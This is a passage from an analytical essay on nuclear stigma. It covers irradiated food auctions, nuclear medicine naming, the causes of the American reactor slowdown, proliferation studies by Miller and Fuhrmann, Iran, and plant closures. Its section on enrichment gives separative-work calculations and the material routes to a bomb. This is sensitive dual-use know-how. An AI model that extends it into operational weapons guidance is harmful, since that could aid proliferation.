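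Buyers can think the activists are almost certainly wrong about irradiated food and still pay less for it, because they gain so little from the treatment. Suppose irradiation makes a sandwich safer by an amount worth ten cents to the person eating it. That person then reads that irradiated food might do them $2,000 of harm, and gives the claim only a one in 10,000 chance of being true. The expected harm is 20 cents, which is more than the ten-cent benefit, so they should choose the ordinary sandwich.

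The auctions also give little support to the idea that the word itself causes the stigma. Both descriptions were about irradiation, and the favourable one raised bids when people read it alone. Research at Kansas State University supports the same conclusion. The trade magazine Agri Marketing reported that 32 percent of consumers favoured irradiation if they had received no brochure about it, compared with 66 percent of those given a brochure attributed to industry and 67 percent of those given the same brochure attributed to the US Department of Agriculture. Fox told the magazine that people react differently to the same information from different sources, but these last two figures barely differ. The process had the same name in all three groups, yet support roughly doubled among people who received a brochure. The auctions suggest, however, that much of this support would disappear once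 an opponent handed out a leaflet too.

### Nuclear medicine kept the word

The word "nuclear" has not been enough to drive patients away from nuclear medicine, even though it correctly suggests radioactivity. Patients swallow, inhale or are injected with a radioactive tracer, and a camera detects the rays it gives off as it collects in the bones, the heart or a tumour. In an article written after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, HealthWorks Collective, a health-care website, put the number of Americans having such scans at about 20 million a year. Henry Wagner, a pioneer of the field, believed that fear of radiation was widespread and growing, but wrote in *Atoms for Peace (and Health)* (2004) that he had never had a patient refuse a nuclear medicine procedure because of it.

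Wagner championed the specialty, and he saw only patients whose doctors had referred them and who had shown up. In an account on AuntMinnie, a website for radiologists, he recalled that the public linked "atomic medicine" with the bomb after the war, and that the field took decades to become established. Some of that delay was technical, because the cameras and tracers that made the scans practical spread only in the 1960s.

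Nuclear medicine is not quite a clean test of whether the word "nuclear" carries stigma, because many patients hardly hear it. Their doctor orders a "bone scan" or a "PET scan". The profession has also looked for softer language. In 2003 Diagnostic Imaging's *Promoters of nuclear industry seek support at SNM for new building* observed that the term "molecular imaging" was giving nuclear medicine "some wiggle room". The Society of Nuclear Medicine added "Molecular Imaging" to its name in 2012, but kept "Nuclear Medicine". It is therefore hard to say that the name did no harm, but patients have continued to accept radioactive material in their bodies from departments with "nuclear" in their name.

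### When a new name helps

A patient who needs a bone scan is already worried and wants an answer, and a doctor they know has recommended the scan and can explain why the small dose of radiation is worth it. A shopper can't see the benefit of irradiating chicken. If the treatment works, the shopper doesn't fall ill and never knows why, and there is untreated chicken on the same shelf. Irradiated food can sell well when people can see the benefit. In 1992 an Illinois grocer sold labelled irradiated strawberries beside ordinary ones, and the irradiated berries kept longer and outsold the others.

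Irradiation also had organised opponents, so shoppers were likely to hear both sides, and hearing both sides had lowered the bids for pork. A new name would not have changed that, because the opponents would have told people what it meant.

*MRIs and the Perception of Risk* argues that there is nothing intrinsically wrong with renaming a procedure to calm the public, especially when experts don't share the fear. That standard seems too loose, because it would also justify calling food irradiation "cold pasteurization". A better test is what people lose when the old word is dropped. Patients lost very little with "nuclear", which misled most of them. The new name also kept "magnetic", which points to the scanner's real danger. In 2001 the magnet killed a six-year-old boy in New York State by pulling an oxygen cylinder into the machine. But shoppers learn from "irradiated" what a company has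 done to their food, and some of them want to know. If they later discover that "cold pasteurization" meant radiation, they have a new reason to distrust the seller, and distrust of whoever manages a hazard contributes to stigma.

Doctors also had the advantage of renaming NMR to MRI early, when few patients had heard of it, so the old name had little bad reputation and nobody had reason to feel tricked. By the time the food industry wanted a new word, shoppers had been reading the old one on labels for years.

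## Did fear of the bomb hold back nuclear power?

Nuclear power stations kept the word "nuclear", and many of their supporters think that fear of the bomb crippled the industry. That is true only if the bomb made people afraid of reactors and this fear stopped plants that companies or governments would otherwise have built. There is some evidence that the bomb made people afraid of reactors. Fear certainly stopped some plants, but much of that fear followed accidents, and in the United States the building boom was ending before the first of those accidents.

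### From death rays to fallout

The fullest account of how the bomb shaped feelings about reactors is *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (2012) by Spencer Weart, a historian of science. He argues that the frightening images of nuclear energy are older than the bomb. Gordin (2012) explains in a review of the book that people writing about radioactivity in the late nineteenth century already imagined death rays, cities of the future and a magical energy that could create as well as kill. Some of their symbols went back to Renaissance alchemy. Weart says in an interview with Matthews (2012), *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart*, that the film monster Godzilla stands for the atomic bomb but also recalls the mad scientist's monster of older stories.

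In Weart's history, fear rose steeply after an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, not after Hiroshima. Radioactive ash from the test fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that that year's tests spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and by 1959 strontium-90, which collects in bone, was showing up in American wheat and milk. Fallout was invisible, poisonous and impossible to defend against, and it might be anywhere. It had nearly all the qualities that Slovic later found in the hazards people dread most.

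After the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 moved American and Soviet tests underground, public concern about nuclear war fell sharply. Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965, although both sides went on building weapons. Weart's most contentious claim is that people displaced their anxiety onto reactors, which could also release invisible radioactive dust.

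The dates fit this claim only loosely. Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers in the late 1960s, and mass opposition appeared only in the 1970s. If anxiety had moved straight from bombs to reactors, reactors should have become unpopular in the mid-1960s. Weart could reply that most people had no reason to think about reactors until somebody proposed one nearby. That is plausible but hard to test, because an unconscious anxiety that can take ten years to surface would fit almost any sequence of events.

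Gordin objects that Weart treats the connection between reactors and bombs as purely symbolic, even though reactors also make plutonium for warheads. Some suspicion of reactors may therefore have been reasonable, though it would still have started with the bomb.

### Do people connect reactors with weapons?

Few of the associations in the Nevada research were about war or weapons, but people may connect nuclear power with weapons without saying so. Baron and Herzog (2020) looked for this connection in two survey experiments in the United States, reported in *Public Opinion on Nuclear Energy and Nuclear Weapons*.

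The first experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 904 people, found that attitudes to civilian and military nuclear technology were related. In the second, with 1,003 people, Baron and Herzog gave participants persuasive information about one of the technologies and found that it also changed their opinion of the other. This helps rule out the possibility that the attitudes are related only because some people distrust the government, or complicated technology in general, and so dislike both. Existing distrust wouldn't make information about one technology change people's opinion of the other.

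Baron and Herzog conclude that attitudes to weapons "may even drive" attitudes to nuclear energy. They are right to be tentative, because the second experiment was exploratory and the influence ran in both directions, so it doesn't single out the bomb as the source. A change of opinion within one survey is also weak evidence of how long the change lasts. The participants answered decades after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so their answers can't show what people thought in 1970, before either accident.

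Even if the connection is real, it may have little effect on whether people support building reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Cognition*, a review of 50 years of research by a think tank that favours nuclear power, reports that the public does tend to confuse nuclear energy with nuclear weapons. But it finds that people's views of the benefits predict their support better than their views of the risks, and that support has risen and fallen mainly with how scarce people felt energy was. This is weaker evidence against the role of fear than it seems, because if the affect heuristic is right, people who dread reactors also rate their benefits lower, and their views of the benefits may partly reflect that dread.

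People can also distrust reactors for reasons unrelated to weapons. In Taiwan, an authoritarian government expanded nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s and gave local people little say. Lovering writes in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that opposition to the reactors was partly opposition to the regime. Weart himself told Matthews that much nuclear anxiety comes from a lack of trust in the authorities.

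### What the three accidents did

About half of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people living within 16 kilometres received about 0.08 millisieverts, or roughly two weeks of natural background radiation. American utilities then cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders, and nobody in the country started building a new reactor for about 30 years. Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010, but about two thirds of its plants were still running at the end of that year. Even an official decision to abandon the technology therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens to reactors.

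The Chernobyl accident in 1986 was far worse and spread contamination across much of Europe. In Finland, positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent, and negative opinion rose from 32 to 44 percent. Finland halted its plans for new reactors and did not start building another until 2005. Italy shut all four of its plants after a 1987 referendum. In 1990, after mass demonstrations, the parliament of Soviet Ukraine declared a five-year moratorium on new plants, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing Nuclear Energy?* recounts.

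Germany first decided to phase out nuclear power in 2000, but reversed the decision shortly before the Fukushima accident of 2011. After the accident, it took about 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity off the grid and set a date for closing the rest. It shut its last three reactors in 2023, a step that Chancellor Friedrich Merz has called irreversible, according to PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power*. The United States and China changed little at first. Gallup found that American support for nuclear energy fell from 62 percent in 2010 to 44 percent in 2016, but other factors, such as cheaper fuel, could also have changed people's minds over those six years.

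To find out whether the accidents reduced construction, Csereklyei analysed 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. In simplified form, her model is

log S = a + b₁ log S′ + b₂ log E′ + b₃L + b₄T + b₅C.

S is the reactor capacity that a country began to build in a given year, S′ is the capacity it began to build the year before, and E′ is its energy consumption in that previous year. L, T and C stand for the accidents at Lucens (a little-known Swiss accident in 1969), Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Each equals 1 in the years when that accident might have been affecting the country, and 0 otherwise. The model also allows for lasting differences between countries.

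Three Mile Island had no detectable effect worldwide (b₄ was −0.02), though a separate analysis of the United States found a very large one. For Chernobyl, b₅ was −0.82, or −0.54 if the model also included a steady trend over time. Because the model uses logarithms, these figures imply drops in new construction of 56 and 42 percent, respectively, for as long as Chernobyl's effect lasted. The percentages are very rough because most countries started no reactors in most years.

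They may also be too large. Csereklyei didn't know how long each accident's effect lasted, so for every country she tried 30,504 combinations of durations and kept the one that fitted best. This procedure can attribute a lull to an accident when it had another cause. The same problem explains why construction seemed to rise slightly after the Lucens accident, which happened at the start of a worldwide boom. Chernobyl happened just as oil prices collapsed, and *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) later found that reactors take longer to build when oil is cheap. The model also attributes the slowdown in France to Chernobyl, although France by then got about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and had little room for more.

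*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) counts operating reactors in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, the yearly increase dropped by between 0.7 and 1.2 reactors per country in democracies and by at most 0.3 elsewhere. But a reactor due to open in 1987 had received its permit years earlier, so a sudden drop in growth has to come from delays, closures and abandoned projects, or from a fall in orders long before the accident. In the United States, the main cause was probably the earlier fall in orders, because regulators granted no construction permits between 1979 and Chernobyl.

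A more novel part of their preliminary paper suggests that the industry's competitors used the fear. Members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against it more often, though they did not speak more about other public safety issues. If this is right, an accident can do the industry lasting damage even where public alarm fades, because it gives organised opponents an opportunity to act.

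### Why American orders had already stopped

Forty percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Hultman and Koomey (2013) in *Three Mile Island*. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. This timing is the main difficulty for Poberejsky and Gex (2024), who argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet.

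The same two researchers gave a fuller explanation in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, an article on Koomey's website. The most important part is slower growth in demand. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3 percent a year after the oil shocks. A utility that expects 7 percent growth has to plan for demand to nearly double in ten years. If growth is 3 percent instead, demand rises by only about a third, and the utility has no use for many of the plants it ordered.

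Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the year's peak demand. The American surplus reached 35 percent in 1975 and stayed between 30 and 41 percent until at least 1984. With that much idle capacity, utilities would have had little reason to order reactors even if the public had supported them.

Money was another problem. A nuclear plant costs a great deal to build and little to run, so its owner has to borrow heavily years before it can sell any electricity. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. The industry had also rushed into larger reactors before it had much experience with smaller ones, and it began building some with as little as a tenth of the design finished. A 1978 law opened the way to competitive power markets, where investors had to cover cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to customers.

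Csereklyei tested interest rates and found no significant effect on construction, which seems to count against part of this explanation. But in her American analysis, the variable for Three Mile Island equals 1 in every year from 1979 to 2009, and real interest rates rose in 1979 and stayed high through the 1980s. A model with one observation a year can hardly be used to separate the effects of the accident and interest rates. For the same reason, the very large effect it attributes to the accident may include some of the effect of weak demand.

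Fear may still have played a part in the early cancellations. The anti-nuclear movement was older than Three Mile Island, and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already hurt the industry's reputation. The 40 percent figure therefore limits only how much one can blame on the accident, not on fear in general.

Coal plants are a useful comparison because they faced the same weak demand and high interest rates but much less public opposition. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2020) examined American coal and nuclear plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, and found that local politics was correlated with the cost and construction time of the nuclear plants but not of the coal plants. Weak demand can explain why the country needed fewer plants, but not this difference. *Power to the People or Regulatory Ratcheting?* (Berndt and Aldrich, 2014) studied more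 than 200 nuclear projects announced between 1954 and 1996, barely half of which produced commercial power. Regulation, collective action such as protest, and features of the reactor best predicted which projects succeeded.

### Did fear make reactors expensive?

Fear could also have stopped reactors indirectly, if it led to rules that made them too expensive. American reactors from the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that later ones routinely took 150 to 200 months, and that costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, after adjusting for inflation.

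Those cost figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. In its data, costs and construction times rose sharply for American reactors that were unfinished when the Three Mile Island accident happened, while most other countries had much milder increases. In South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the reactors, costs fell steadily, which should not have happened if the technology itself made rising costs unavoidable.

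In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Grubler disputed this evidence. The figures are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. The Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. The French figures omit €10 billion of a total of €83 billion, including engineering and labour costs. Even on the published numbers, the critics say, costs rose from the 1970s onwards in nearly every country. France, Germany and Britain all had overruns and delays, though none of them had an accident like Three Mile Island.

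Much of this criticism is fair, and it makes South Korea weak evidence for optimism. But the contrast between the United States and France remains. The missing €10 billion would raise the French total by about 14 percent, whereas American costs rose roughly tenfold. The critics also accept that Three Mile Island raised American costs through stricter rules and delays that added interest. The most likely interpretation is that reactors became more expensive in most places, and that something about the United States made the problem much worse there.

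In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. The cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled, although most technologies get cheaper with experience. Repeating a design did not bring costs down either. For three of the four most common standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

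They then broke down the cost of one common design, the Westinghouse four-loop plant, into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect expenses such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings caused 72 percent of the cost increase. The managers of the government database that supplied these figures blamed the growing number of safety rules and the industry's hurried reactions to them. Workers had to redo finished work as designs changed, and morale suffered. But the managers also blamed companies for leaving too little time between engineering and construction. From 1976 to 2017, the cost of the building that surrounds the reactor more than doubled, only partly because of safety rules.

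Even where a rule did raise costs, fear may not have been the reason for it. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators didn't notice. The same fault had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Engineers asked for a warning to be sent to similar plants, but the request got lost in the bureaucracy. Rules that prevent such failures are part of the cost of running reactors safely and shouldn't be counted as a cost of stigma. A rule that forces builders to tear out sound work for no gain in safety is an overreaction. None of these cost studies separates the two kinds of rules, so they don't show how much of the increase came from overreaction.

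Some companies also coped with the new rules much better than others. One example in the Breakthrough Institute's summary of the cost study is St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which was under construction when the accident happened. Its owners finished it in six years for about $3,100 per kilowatt, less than a third of the cost of the most expensive plants.

### How much can each cause explain?

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the damage came from fear and what percentage from economics, but the two multiplied each other. Imagine a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, which its owner borrows in equal amounts over the construction period. Ignoring inflation, the bill on opening day depends on how long construction takes and on the interest rate:

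| | 5 percent interest | 12 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| Built in 5 years | $1.13 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Built in 12 years | $1.36 billion | $2.13 billion |

Higher interest alone adds $0.21 billion and delay alone adds $0.23 billion, but together they add $1 billion. More than half of that increase comes from the combination, so it can't sensibly be assigned to either one. If protests and new rules caused the delay, they were ruinous largely because borrowing was so expensive, and high interest rates did the most harm to plants that were already late.

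Weak demand is the best explanation for why American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, and it would probably have kept orders low into the mid-1980s even without an accident. Three Mile Island mattered most to the plants already under construction, which made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Fear was much more important in Italy and Germany, where governments closed reactors that were already running. High construction costs cannot explain those closures, because the owners had already paid them.

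Fear of the bomb can explain only part of the effect that fear had on nuclear power. Under the generous assumptions that fear of every kind accounts for half of the reactors America never built, and that the bomb accounts for half of that fear, the bomb would be responsible for a quarter of them. The true share could be lower, and no study has traced every step from anxiety about nuclear war to a cancelled plant.

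Fear of the bomb also does little to explain why some countries built so many more reactors than others. France had nuclear weapons and tested them in the atmosphere until 1974. In 1985 it had 43 reactors and the United States had 90, though France had less than a quarter of the population. French people had seen the same images of nuclear explosions, but a state-owned utility was building France's reactors to a few standard designs, and opponents had far fewer chances to delay construction in court than in the United States.

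## Did the weapons link justify suspicion of civilian nuclear power?

Nuclear power is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both peaceful and weapons uses, and a civilian programme gives a state some of what it needs to build a bomb. A person can therefore distrust reactors without confusing them with bombs. The weapons link is a good reason for strict controls on a few kinds of nuclear facility, but a much weaker reason to oppose power stations everywhere.

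### From reactor fuel to a bomb

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the kind that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer around 90 percent. Enrichment plants raise the share by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier uranium-238 outwards. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel could also enrich uranium enough for a bomb, although the fuel itself can't explode like one.

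Going from 4 percent to 90 percent sounds like most of the job, but most of the work comes earlier. Engineers measure it in separative work units. They give each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The work required is the total value of the enriched product and the waste, minus the total value of the uranium that went in.

To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235, a state has to process about 218 kilograms of natural uranium if its waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. This takes 193 units of enrichment work. Reaching 4 percent takes 128 units, so two thirds of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. About nine tenths is done by the time it reaches 20 percent.

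Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If none of those are lost, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms to reach 4 percent uranium-235, and only 167 more to reach 90 percent.

An enrichment plant that supplies even one power station is also very large for making bombs. If a reactor uses 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent each year, the plant that makes this fuel could instead produce nearly 550 kilograms a year enriched to 90 percent, enough for about 20 bombs at 25 kilograms each. To make the switch, its operators would have to reconnect the centrifuges, and inspectors might notice.

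The other route to a bomb is plutonium. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays mixed into the spent fuel. A heavily shielded chemical plant must then dissolve the fuel and separate the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons are best suited to producing plutonium for weapons. But the far more common light-water reactors also make plutonium that works in weapons, as the political scientist Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*.

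A state that has only a power reactor can't build a bomb, because its fresh fuel isn't enriched enough and it can't extract the plutonium from its spent fuel. Most states with reactors don't make their own fuel. In 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 produced fuel rods for light-water reactors. A state can also make a uranium bomb without a reactor. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges and hide them quite easily.

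### Atoms for Peace and India's test

As early as 1946, the US government's Acheson-Lilienthal report, which examined whether an international body could control nuclear technology, concluded that weapons and peaceful atomic energy relied on "the same industry and same technology". Governments never agreed on international control. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing the technology for peaceful purposes instead, and under his Atoms for Peace programme the United States offered other countries reactors and training. Officials also hoped that exports would give the United States influence. A 1957 National Security Council report argued that American leadership in civilian technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

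Canada supplied India with a reactor in the 1950s, for peaceful purposes only. India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2012), writing about his book *Atomic Assistance*, treats the case as part of a wider pattern. For example, the man who ran South Africa's nuclear explosives programme in the 1970s had trained in the United States under Atoms for Peace. But the Indian case, the best-known example of civilian technology being used to make a bomb, involved a research reactor that generated no electricity.

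When India conducted its test, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had been in force for four years, though India had refused to join. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty guaranteed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the members that already had weapons promised to work towards disarmament. But peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, so a member can come close to having a bomb while claiming to respect the treaty. Miller quotes two critics who call this a "giant loophole".

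Supplier countries tried to narrow the weapons link in the 1970s by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions for exports. The United States opposed proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which said they needed it for energy. In each case it either stopped at least part of the deal or won stronger safeguards. From 1978, American law required customers to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. A stricter model is the 2009 "Gold Standard" agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, under which the Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether (Cleary, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, 2012).

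### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of apparently innocent help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. A 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which Miller cites, found a similar pattern for countries that received technical aid on the fuel cycle from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections.

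Assistance may not have caused all of this, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. But that help may still bring the government closer to a bomb.

Miller's narrower study compared how often countries with and without a nuclear energy program began to pursue weapons between 1954 and 2000. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy program only if it had a power reactor running or under construction. In the table, a country-year is one country observed for one year, and the numbers of weapons programs are calculated from his percentages.

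| | Country-years | Weapons programmes begun | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

The result depends on whether reactors under construction count. If they do, countries with energy programmes started weapons programmes more than twice as often. But richer and more industrialised countries can more easily build both reactors and bombs. When Miller controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were 1.4 times as high in countries with energy programmes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24. If a country without reactors has a 0.2 percent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, its chance over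 50 years is about 10 percent, and odds 1.4 times as high would raise that to 13 percent.

Miller ran nine models, using three measures of energy programmes and three sets of controls. In seven, energy programmes appeared to make weapons programmes less likely, but no effect was distinguishable from zero. He acknowledges that the tests have limited statistical power because there were so few weapons programmes. Four began in countries with reactors running or under construction. By a standard approximation, without any controls, that number is compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to one about eight times as high.

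The data therefore give more support to Miller's claim that energy programmes rarely lead to weapons than to the claim that such programmes make no difference. They don't show that reactors prevent proliferation, although some advocates say they do. *Pro-nuclear environmentalists in denial about power/weapons connections*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE International, rightly criticises one advocate for citing Miller as proof that nuclear power makes a country less likely to seek a bomb.

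Energy programmes also didn't clearly help countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. North Korea is hard to classify, and moving it to the group with energy programmes would change the success rates to 50 percent for that group and 29 percent for the other.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. He also counted research reactors and training, which Miller deliberately left out. These don't fully explain the difference, because Fuhrmann found that agreements about nuclear power, taken separately, were also associated with pursuing weapons. Most plausibly, nuclear knowledge and equipment make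 a bomb easier to build, while running power stations gives a government reasons not to build one.

### How a power station can restrain a government

Power stations are hard to hide and usually depend on foreign suppliers. Miller argues that this makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful.

One test of whether reactors attract attention used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of assessments if the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in 52 percent if it had none. But they overestimated it in 48 percent of assessments if the country had such a reactor, and in 15 percent if it didn't. Reactors seem to have made analysts more suspicious without making them more accurate. Even so, a government planning a secret bomb would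 want its rivals to underestimate its programme, and analysts did so less often when the country had a reactor.

This suspicion sometimes focused on reactors and missed enrichment. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in 1981, American analysts assumed that Iraq would need another large reactor from abroad to get a bomb by the 1990s. In 1983 they reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War led to the end of its programme.

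Countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme also faced American sanctions more often than those without one, in 29 percent of years compared with 9 percent. Taiwan shows why such pressure can work. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the plants' fuel. Swedish officials had planned from the late 1940s to produce plutonium for weapons as a by-product of nuclear energy. They later found that the most economical reactors needed American fuel, which came with inspections, and that building a bomb would put their electricity plans at risk.

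Miller admits that these are easy cases for his argument, because both places were friendly to the United States and had other reasons to give in. India, Pakistan and South Africa got around the restraints by using energy programmes to justify the plants that produced material for their bombs. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when it had other priorities.

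Much of this restraint exists because people were suspicious. Governments that feared reactors would spread the bomb demanded inspections and threatened to cut off fuel, and these measures helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Miller calls the fear at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". A low rate of proliferation therefore can't prove the fear was groundless, any more than the small death toll from infected British beef proves the precautions were unnecessary.

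### Iran

American nuclear aid to Iran began in 1957, when the two countries were allies, and ended in 1979. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Fuhrmann writes that the aid included a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and shielded "hot cells" in which technicians can separate plutonium. Between 1988 and 1992, Iran used material from that reactor in secret reprocessing experiments.

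Iran's power station played a less direct part. Construction at Bushehr started in 1975 but stopped during the Iran-Iraq War, and the weapons programme began while the site was idle. Miller therefore questions counting Iran as a country whose energy programme came before its weapons programme. Without Iran, the raw association between energy programmes and weapons is weaker and no longer close to statistical significance.

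But Bushehr did give Iran a civilian reason to want enrichment, and Iran defended its enrichment plants by citing its treaty right to peaceful technology. This is the clearest recent example of a country using an energy programme as political cover. The excuse was never very strong, because Russia supplies the power station's fuel. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme well beyond what the treaty required, but the United States abandoned the deal three years later.

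In June 2025 Israel and the United States carried out their long-standing threats to use force against Iran, as a foreword from Harvard's Belfer Center recounts. They bombed its enrichment plants but not the Bushehr power station. The strikes damaged the programme, but in March 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) still judged Iran to be committed to pursuing a nuclear weapons programme. The attacks also made Iran's leaders feel more vulnerable, and in Fuhrmann's data threatened countries were the most likely to use civilian nuclear assistance to build weapons.

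Iran's nuclear programme is strong evidence that civilian aid can help a weapons programme, and that a right to peaceful technology is dangerous if it includes enrichment. It gives little reason to suspect power stations whose owners buy their fuel and return it once it is spent.

### Controls on fuel-making or opposition to reactors?

The link between civilian and military nuclear technology is real, though people sometimes exaggerate it. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, argued that journalists, diplomats and scholars had misread inspectors' reports and overstated how many states could build a bomb quickly. But the physics connecting the two technologies is not in dispute, and India's test and Iran's experiments both used civilian equipment.

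The case for controlling enrichment and reprocessing is strong because these steps produce bomb material. A country with only a few reactors can rarely justify either on economic grounds, so it usually loses little by buying fuel from abroad. The controls restrict the dangerous steps and leave the rest of civilian nuclear power alone. They won't stop a state from building centrifuges in secret, but they take away its best excuse for building them openly.

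The controls also create political problems. They let some countries keep plants that others may not build, and an importer has to trust its suppliers not to withhold fuel over an unrelated dispute. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) calls the conditions that the United States attaches to nuclear cooperation difficult and controversial. Fuhrmann wanted every customer to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and complained that the American government showed little enthusiasm for applying that rule to everyone.

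Opposing reactors everywhere is much harder to justify on these grounds. By Miller's count, 28 countries ran or began building power reactors between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing nuclear weapons. They include Japan, Finland and West Germany, all of which had dangerous neighbours. Building another power station in a country that already has the bomb does not create a new nuclear-armed state. Opponents in France had a better case in the early years, because the country's first gas-cooled reactors made plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. The light-water reactors that later supplied most French electricity were not built to make plutonium for weapons.

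The weapons link can still be a sound reason to refuse a sale to a particular government. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center also treats it as a reason to limit nuclear exports in general. Its *Nuclear Power's Weapons Link* criticises the nuclear advocate Michael Shellenberger, who believes that a reactor's weapons potential deters a country's enemies and that American exporters should advertise it. Suppliers should worry if buyers want reactors for that reason. But refusing all exports would also give up the leverage that worked in Taiwan, and buyers might turn to suppliers who impose fewer conditions. A Belfer Center brief based on Miller's research warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry is already weakening that leverage. To the extent that fear of the bomb contributed to the decline, it may have made proliferation slightly harder to prevent.

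## What did closing nuclear plants cost?

When a reactor closes, other power stations must replace its electricity, and some of those also kill people. Coal smoke causes early deaths from heart and lung disease, although nobody can trace an individual death to a particular power station. The best evidence on the effects of closures comes from reactors that were running when governments or regulators shut them, while estimates for reactors that were never built are far more speculative.

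### From lost electricity to lost lives

Researchers first work out which power stations ran more because a reactor stopped. They then estimate how much extra pollution those stations gave off, how many people breathed it and how many died early as a result. They add the climate damage and any rise in the cost of electricity, and subtract the benefits of the closure, such as a lower risk of accidents. The first step is the hardest, because nobody can observe how much each station would have run with the reactor still open.

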